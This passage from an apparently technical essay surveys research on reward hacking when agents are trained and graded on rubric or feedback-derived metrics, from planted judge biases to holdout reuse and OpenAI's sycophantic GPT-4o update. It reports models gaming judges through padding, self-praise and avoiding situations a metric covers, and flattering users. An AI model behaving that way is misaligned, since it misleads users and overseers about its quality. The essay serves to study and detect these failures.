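This explanation fits the data, but it rests on correlations, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Training a second policy on rubrics with more weight on errors and padding would test the explanation directly, but they didn't do this. HealthBench offers a partial comparison because its criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence. On HealthBench questions, the trained policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own questions. However,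 the policy had never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, which could also explain the smaller drop.

The judges who worked without rubrics weren't neutral either. Their instructions told them to rate the five qualities in the table, count false claims, and mark down long answers with several errors. Conciseness and relevance both penalise padding. Judges with other instructions might have valued completeness more. The study also didn't have patients or doctors compare the answers. The result is still a serious warning, because users would probably object to an answer that is nearly three times as long and less accurate.

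This also makes the HealthBench scores less reassuring. Under the strong judge, those scores rose and then held steady while the overall ratings without a rubric fell. HealthBench is independent of the training judge and rubrics, but it is also a list of criteria, so a policy whose answers cover more points can score well on both HealthBench and the training rubrics.

### Planting a bias in the judge

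In ordinary training, nobody knows a judge's biases in advance, so it is hard to say which one a policy has exploited or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the biases themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric and another checks for a single irrelevant feature. The policy learns from the combined score:

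training score = rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the planted feature

The rubric score alone serves as the reference score. The planted features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on both VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench. They marked the start of hacking as the step where the scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

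Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, perhaps because such features are rare in those answers and the policy didn't happen to produce them in time.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Start of hacking (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
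| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. The policy generally found a feature sooner when its odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces everything a good answer contains, so a feature that often appears in good answers spreads before anything else in training favors it. Six runs are too few to establish this, but the order in which the features were found stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

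Once a feature appeared in the policy's outputs, it usually spread quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder for the policy to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the fixed format 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

The last column shows how hacking affected benchmark scores. Without a planted feature, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the score on IFBench, the instruction-following test for the VerInstruct runs, from 31.7 to 33.3. Every run with hacking did worse. Self-praise did the most damage, but it appeared last, so a short trial run would have missed it. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, would also have missed it in the VerInstruct run, where the self-praising policy scored 10.5, slightly above its starting score of 10.3. Wang and colleagues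 suspect that Arena-Hard's judge favored the policy's new habits.

Self-praise is the most relevant of these features for agents, because a trajectory can include the agent's own commentary, which AutoLibra's judge will read.

Developers who read the logs may be able to catch such habits. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compared early and late answers without seeing the separate scores. On average, it dated the start of hacking to within 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six cases.

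CHERRL makes hacking easier than usual. Its bonus is reliable, and it is large given that a rubric score above 0.5 counted as success. A real judge's biases are weaker, less consistent and mixed together. Qwen3-4B is also a small model, and the judge that supplied the reference score may have had its own biases.

### Avoiding situations that a metric covers

AutoLibra leaves attempts rated "not applicable" out of a metric's score, so a policy could also raise its score without improving if attempts it would have failed received that rating instead. This risk is inferred from the scoring rule, and no published result shows a policy doing this.

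Suppose a shopping agent makes 40 attempts, and a metric rates how well it uses menus. It gets +1 on 20 attempts, -1 on 10 and "not applicable" on 10, so it scores 67% (20 of the 30 applicable attempts). After training, it stops opening menus in the ten attempts where it used to make mistakes. The judge now marks these "not applicable", and the score rises to 100%. The agent is no better at using menus, and it may have stopped doing part of its job.

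Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and the obvious adaptation is the share of applicable metrics rated +1. Suppose the agent has +1 on k of m applicable metrics and could enter a situation where one more would apply. If its chance of handling that situation well is p, entering it raises the expected reward only when

(k + p)/(m + 1) > k/m, which simplifies to p > k/m

If the score is the average of the applicable ratings, each +1 or -1, an agent that gets +1 on 90% of its other metrics would gain by avoiding any situation it handles well less than 90% of the time. The better the agent becomes elsewhere, the more situations it has reason to avoid. Adding up the ratings instead, with "not applicable" as zero, weakens this incentive. Entering a situation that the agent handles well with probability p then changes the total by 2p - 1 on average, so the agent gains by avoiding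 it only when p is below 50%.

Zhu and colleagues selected their fine-tuning data by total scores, which probably gave the agent little incentive to avoid difficult situations. But their reported average metric score ignores "not applicable" ratings, so part of its 24-point rise could have come from some metrics applying less often. Counting how often each metric applied before and after training would show whether this happened.

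An agent can avoid some metrics more easily than others. If the user asks for results sorted by price, a metric for following that request applies whatever the agent does, as long as the judge reads the task. Whether *Element Interaction Accuracy* applies depends more on what the agent chooses to click. *Error Recovery & Adjustment* applies only after something has gone wrong, so an agent could escape it by working carefully or by giving up before trying anything difficult. Giving up would usually lower the agent's success rate, but avoiding questions to the user because it tends to ask them badly might not.

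### What carries over to metrics from feedback

Mahmoud et al. and Wang et al. trained models to write single answers, using rubrics that people or models had written for each question. Neither study used metrics induced from comments or trained an agent on long trajectories. Their results apply to AutoLibra only to the extent that the causes of those results are also present there.

Judging errors probably carry over to AutoLibra, because it also relies on a language model to apply rules written in plain language. They could matter more there, because AutoLibra uses the same few metrics for every task, so a policy that learns to exploit one misreading can raise its score on all of them. A rubric for a single question gives less opportunity for this, although the errors Mahmoud and colleagues found recurred across thousands of different criteria.

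The bias towards adding content may be weaker in metrics made from people's comments. Comments include complaints, and AutoLibra lists bad behaviours under each metric, so its metrics also penalise some things. But people can only comment on what the agent has done. The base model's medical answers were about 2,100 characters each, and someone reading them might never have complained about length. Metrics made from those comments would not have covered brevity, and the trained policy could have tripled the length of its answers without scoring lower.

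New comments in each round, as in AutoLibra's iterative procedure, should reduce this problem. Gao and colleagues calculated what a similar approach might achieve with reward models. If developers divide a training run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, their formula predicts a final reference score higher by

βd ln k

For three stages, the gain is about 1.1βd. This calculation, which Gao and colleagues didn't test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. It also leaves the losses from ordinary noise unchanged. AutoLibra's gain would probably be smaller, because each round keeps the old definitions and can use the same judge. New comments could add a metric for long-winded answers, but a judge swayed by self-praise would apply that metric with the same bias.

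## How to grade an agent that was trained on the same feedback

When a developer has collected comments on an agent, induced metrics from them, and trained the agent to score well on those metrics, a higher score on the same metrics is weak evidence that the agent is better. Starting again with new comments and new metrics would be expensive. Cheaper options separate only some parts of the evaluation from training and share the rest.

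### The case for each side

The main argument for using one set of feedback for both jobs is that feedback is scarce. In each round of AutoLibra's improvement experiments, people commented on only 18 trajectories. At 1.5 aspects per comment, that is about 27 aspects. A developer who holds back a third of them has 18 for inducing metrics and 9 for testing. If the true coverage is 85%, a test on nine aspects has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so it can hardly distinguish a good set of metrics from a mediocre one. The metrics will also be worse because they come from less feedback.

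Using the same criteria for training and grading also makes sense because the agent should learn what it will be graded on. Suppose users want the agent to ask before it spends their money. If the developer uses this criterion only in the test, the agent never learns it and will probably fail. Training hasn't contaminated the measurement in that case, but the product is worse because the agent wasn't taught something users want.

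The argument for separating training metrics from grading metrics is that a score is no longer independent evidence once an agent has been trained to raise it. For example, an agent trained on "asks before buying" may only have learned to write "as you confirmed earlier" in its notes, without asking. Collecting more scores from the same judge doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake each time.

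I think both arguments are right. They conflict less than they seem to because training and grading can share a criterion if they measure it differently. For example, the developer could train the agent on a judge's ratings for "asks before buying" and then test it by searching the shop's records for orders the user hadn't confirmed.

When feedback is scarce, a developer can also use the same comments for both grading and training, as long as the grading comes first. AutoLibra collects new comments in every round, so a developer can use each batch to grade the current agent and metrics before adding it to the pool. Grading the final agent still requires one last batch that nobody uses to improve it.

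### What can be kept apart

| What the developer keeps apart | Error this exposes | Error that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback: comments not used for induction | Metrics that fit only the comments they came from | Problems that no commenter noticed |
| Tasks: tasks not used in training | Instructions or habits that suit only the training tasks | Judging errors that recur on every task |
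| Criteria: a second list from other people or other feedback | Criteria missing from the training list | Criteria missing from both lists |
| Judge: a different model or a person applies the same list | The training judge's misreadings | Missing criteria, and mistakes that both judges make |
| Outcome measure: a check of the environment, or a comparison without a rubric | Both judging errors and missing criteria | Anything the check ignores or the people comparing don't notice |

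A second judge can't reveal a missing criterion. If no metric covers permission, a stronger judge that applies the same metrics will also give high marks to an agent that orders climbing gear without being asked. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment had this problem. Their panel preferred the trained policy when grading with the rubrics, but preferred the original model when grading without them.

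To compare agents without a rubric, a developer can show someone the old and new agents' attempts at the same task, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which is better and why. If the answers contradict the metrics, having a second judge apply the metrics to the same attempts can help find the cause. If the second judge disagrees with the training judge, the problem is probably the training judge. If they agree, the metrics are probably missing something. But comparisons take time, and with only 50 pairs, even a 60-40 split could easily be due to chance.

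An environment check is easier to repeat, but it only covers what its author thought to check. A program that looks for the right products on the last page won't detect an unwanted order unless it also compares the shop's orders before and after the attempt.

### Why a held-out set wears out

Held-out tasks and comments stop being independent when a developer uses them to make decisions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *The reusable holdout* with data that contain no pattern. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a random label of +1 or -1, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout.

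An imaginary analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label, and keeps those whose correlation has the same sign in the training half and the holdout half of the data and is larger than one standard error in each. The analyst then builds a classifier in which these attributes vote on each label, and tests it on the holdout. With 500 attributes, the classifier appears to be right more than 63% of the time, but its true accuracy is 50% because the labels are random.

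Chance accounts for the 63%. About one attribute in 20 passes the check by chance, or roughly 500 of the 10,000. In the holdout, their average correlation with the label is about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Over 500 attributes, this shifts the vote towards the right label by about 7.6, compared with a random spread of √500, or about 22. A normally distributed vote with that shift and spread is right about 63% of the time. The analyst used the holdout only to decide which attributes to keep, never to fit a model, but the small chance correlations of the 500 kept attributes added up.

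Something similar happens when a developer keeps each prompt change that raises the score on held-out tasks. Some of those changes will have raised it only by chance, so the final score will overstate how well the agent performs.

Statisticians can correct for many comparisons if the analyst lists them in advance. This is much harder when each result influences what the analyst tries next, as it does when someone improves an agent. According to *The Generic Holdout*, a dataset of n examples may support a number of questions exponential in n if the analyst fixes them beforehand, but only linear in n if the analyst chooses each one after seeing earlier answers. Cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, doesn't solve the problem, because the same data still guide the choices and test the result.

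### How Thresholdout works

Dwork and colleagues' solution is to put a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst can explore the training set freely but can only ask the program about the holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a longer paper by the same researchers, gives the full procedure. For each question, the program calculates the average score on the training set, t, and on the holdout, h. With a small threshold T and a budget B, it then follows this rule:

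if |h - t| ≤ T + noise, the answer is t

otherwise, the answer is h + noise, and B falls by 1

Suppose T is 0.04 and a new prompt succeeds on 62% of the training tasks and 61% of the holdout tasks. The program will probably return 62%, so the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If the next prompt scores 75% and 63%, the program returns a score near 63% and deducts one from the budget. It stops returning scores when the budget reaches zero.

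The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any individual. Changing one holdout example barely changes the probability of any answer, so the analyst can't tailor a model to particular examples. The number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of questions that fail the check grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. On the random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

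The guarantee has little direct use for someone with a few dozen tasks. For 20 questions, a tolerance of 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula in the proof requires about 1.1 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof aren't meant to be applied directly. In their experiment 10,000 examples were enough, but that is still far more than most agent developers have.

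The guarantee also has conditions that agent evaluations often break:

- The examples must be independent and come from the same population. Three attempts at each of six tasks aren't 18 independent examples, and a new environment is a new population.
- Each score must be an average of values between 0 and 1. A success rate qualifies. AutoLibra's metric scores don't, because they leave out "not applicable" ratings and so have a denominator that changes with the agent.
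- The developer must not look at the holdout directly. Reading a few failed trajectories reveals much more than a score does.

Most importantly, Thresholdout doesn't test whether the score measures the right thing. If a judge overrates agents that praise themselves, such an agent will score well on the training tasks, the holdout and every future task, and Thresholdout would report that score accurately. New tasks can expose overfitting, but reward hacking often carries over to them.

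### Choosing metrics and checkpoints on one validation set

Hardt (2015), who helped develop Thresholdout, warns in the blog post *The reusable holdout* that scores on a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable as engineers repeatedly use it to choose models and settings.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest test score can greatly overstate its success rate when the test set is small. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints of an agent, all with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 40 tasks. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 65% on average. Similar checkpoints tested on the same tasks usually have errors in the same direction, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the developer can't tell how much smaller from the winning score.

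Someone using induced metrics might rely on one validation set to decide how many metrics to induce, which judge to use, which prompt to keep and when to stop training. Each choice favours options that happened to do well on that set. The safest approach is to make all these choices on the validation set and then run the chosen agent once on a separate test set.

A separate test set needs no human annotation if a program can check success, as with the 34 held-out tasks that Zhu and colleagues used in Baba-Is-AI. Developers can therefore use most of their scarce comments for induction and rely on a larger set of automatically checked tasks for the final test. Testing behaviour that no program can check will still require some new comments.

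A small team can also limit what it learns from each test. Dwork and colleagues describe a method, SparseValidate, that gives only yes-or-no answers and limits how many can be yes. Suppose a new version must beat the old one by a margin wide enough that a version that is no better passes only one time in 1,000. By the tenth version, the nine earlier answers could have formed 512 different sequences, each of which might have led the team to a different tenth version. The chance that a tenth version passes without being better could then be as high as 512 in 1,000. If the team stops testing after two passes, the nine earlier answers can include at most one yes, which leaves ten possible sequences and a chance of at most 10 in 1,000.

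Reference scores also become less reliable when they are used to guide training. If a developer stops training when the reference score peaks, that peak will tend to be too high because the score was used to choose the checkpoint. Developers can instead use Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalisation gap as a hint about when to stop, which keeps the reference score independent of that choice.

### Hiding some of the criteria at each step

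A developer can also make the training score harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this by ignoring a random part of the rubric, chosen anew at each training step. The policy writes 16 answers to a question, and the judge checks them against the whole rubric, but the reward counts only some of the criteria. The same criteria count for all 16 answers, so the comparison between them is fair.

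Dropping criteria at random makes an answer's lead less reliable when it depends on fewer criteria, but doesn't change which answers do better on average. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The lead on one criterion becomes either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the lead spread over four has a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore gives a noisier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

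They trained Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on questions from other collections, with different criteria. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded these answers. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, which is why the researchers used it only for testing. Its scores for the largest model were:

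| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average over steps 400-600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, the medical policy's score from the stronger judge peaked around step 240, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the science policy filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit.

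Dropout reduced the later decline but hardly changed the best scores. The best score without dropout was about 1 point higher in medicine and 10 points higher in science than the average over steps 400-600 with 50% dropout, so stopping at the peak would have worked better than continuing to train with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who has no good reference score to show when to stop.

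The medical results are also uncertain because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model with 50% dropout, which they trained twice. Its average scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so one run showed a gain of 3 points and the other none. The largest model's science gains of 6 to 7 points are more convincing.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues' Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. They report that it beat ordinary dropout in both fields at every model size. For the 4-billion-parameter medical model, however, it scored 2.8 points higher in the later pair of runs but 1.1 points lower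 in the earlier pair.

AutoLibra would probably benefit from grouping, since three of its Baba-Is-AI metrics penalise walking into walls. But it usually produces about ten metrics, whereas the rubrics in these experiments averaged almost 30 criteria, so dropping half of its metrics could leave important behaviour unrewarded for a whole step. Even with the longer medical rubrics, dropping 60% gave a lower score than dropping none. Dropout also can't help when a criterion is missing from the full set.

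### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OnlineRubrics, a method that adds missing criteria to rubrics during training. It starts from rubrics that people wrote for each question. At each training step, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from either the original model or the policy from the previous step. The language model turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the rubric for that question.

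In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards answers that mention limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid also gets full marks, because no criterion penalises padding. The researchers found that some of the criteria added during training discouraged this kind of excess, such as "over-specification and over-enumeration".

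They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on general and expert questions. GPQA-Diamond, in the last row of the table, tests the model trained on expert questions, and the other rows test the one trained on general questions. The last column is for comparisons with the previous step's policy:

| Measure | Before training | Human-written rubrics | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions, human-written criteria | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
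| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |

Rezaei and colleagues report gains of up to 8 points over human-written rubrics alone. The largest gain is on AlpacaEval, where a language model chooses between answers, and most of it disappears after adjusting for length. Compared with the untrained model, the final policy gained 25 points on the ordinary win rate but only 2.2 on the length-adjusted rate. Much of its success seems to come from writing longer answers, even though some of the new criteria discouraged padding. The gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but it amounts to about four of the benchmark's 198 questions.

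The first row of the table is a good example of separate grading. The held-out questions had only human-written criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers instead of GPT-4.1-mini, the training judge. The researchers needed fixed criteria to compare policies over time, since a policy's training score can fall just because its rubric has become stricter.

OnlineRubrics resembles AutoLibra's practice of adding metrics in each round, but a language model proposes the criteria without new human feedback. It can react to changes within a single training step, while people need hours to comment on new trajectories. However, the model may add criteria that no user cares about. A developer could combine the two approaches by having people approve or reject the proposed criteria between rounds.

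### Training the rubric writer on verified outcomes

A different problem arises when the same model writes the rubric and does the work. If training rewards it for meeting its own criteria, it can improve its score by choosing easier ones. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SERA, a system that tries to prevent this. Its agent splits a task into subtasks and gives each one to a copy of itself. Before a copy starts, the parent agent writes a short weighted rubric for the subtask. The rubric then stays fixed, so the parent can't adapt it to the result. When the copy finishes, the same model scores the work against the rubric.

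To train the rubric writer, the researchers copy the environment at the point where the agent delegates a subtask and run that subtask several times. A program or an outside judge labels each run a success or a failure. If a successful run scores s₁ and a failed run scores s₂, the loss for the pair is

max(0, δ - s₁ + s₂)

where δ is the margin by which the success should win. With δ at 0.2, scores of 0.7 for the success and 0.6 for the failure give a loss of 0.1. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give no loss. A rubric that every attempt passes can't separate successes from failures, so the writer gains nothing from making its criteria too easy.

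Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on two text environments, one about crafting items and the other about coordinating several agents. Fixed checks in the environments determined whether the whole task succeeded:

| Reward for subtasks | Crafting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail from a program or judge | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Scores from untrained rubrics | 72.3% | 51.1% |
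| Scores from rubrics trained on verified outcomes | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, with a further reward for useful delegation | 74.3% | 65.1% |

Lyu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for rubrics that spread scores widely, whether or not the higher scores went to successful runs. Success on the crafting tasks fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. A criterion that separates runs is therefore useful only if it scores the better runs higher.

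The final success rates are strong evidence because they don't depend on the agent's own scores. Verification during training was weaker in the coordination environment, where a language model supplied the labels for subtasks. The agent still applies its own rubrics, so it could learn to produce work that it overrates. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They tested only one small model in two artificial environments.

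A similar check could help AutoLibra when one model plays the game, induces the metrics and rewrites the prompt, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Baba-Is-AI. The developer could keep a metric only if successful attempts tend to score higher on it than failed attempts at the same task. But this check should apply only to metrics meant to predict success. Asking for permission may not make an agent succeed more often, so the check could discard a metric for it that users want.

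### User ratings in the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI describes what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

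User ratings played a part in both training and testing. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI doesn't report testing how much each change contributed, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

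Before the release, the new model generally did well on the company's standard test sets, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Such tests look at thumbs ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. Because the test used new conversations, it could have caught a model that had merely memorised its training data. But it couldn't independently check the ratings, because users who reward flattery during training will also reward it in a test.

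Some expert testers, who had talked to the model without a fixed list of criteria, said it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. An earlier company statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

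Of OpenAI's checks, the testers' impressions were the closest to a comparison without a rubric, and only they picked up the problem before release. But a report that the model seemed "slightly off" is hard to weigh against a successful A/B test. If the testers had compared the old and new models' answers to the same messages and written down what bothered them, OpenAI might have had a specific complaint to investigate, and perhaps a metric for sycophancy, before the release. The company has since added tests for sycophancy, and says it will block a release over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.
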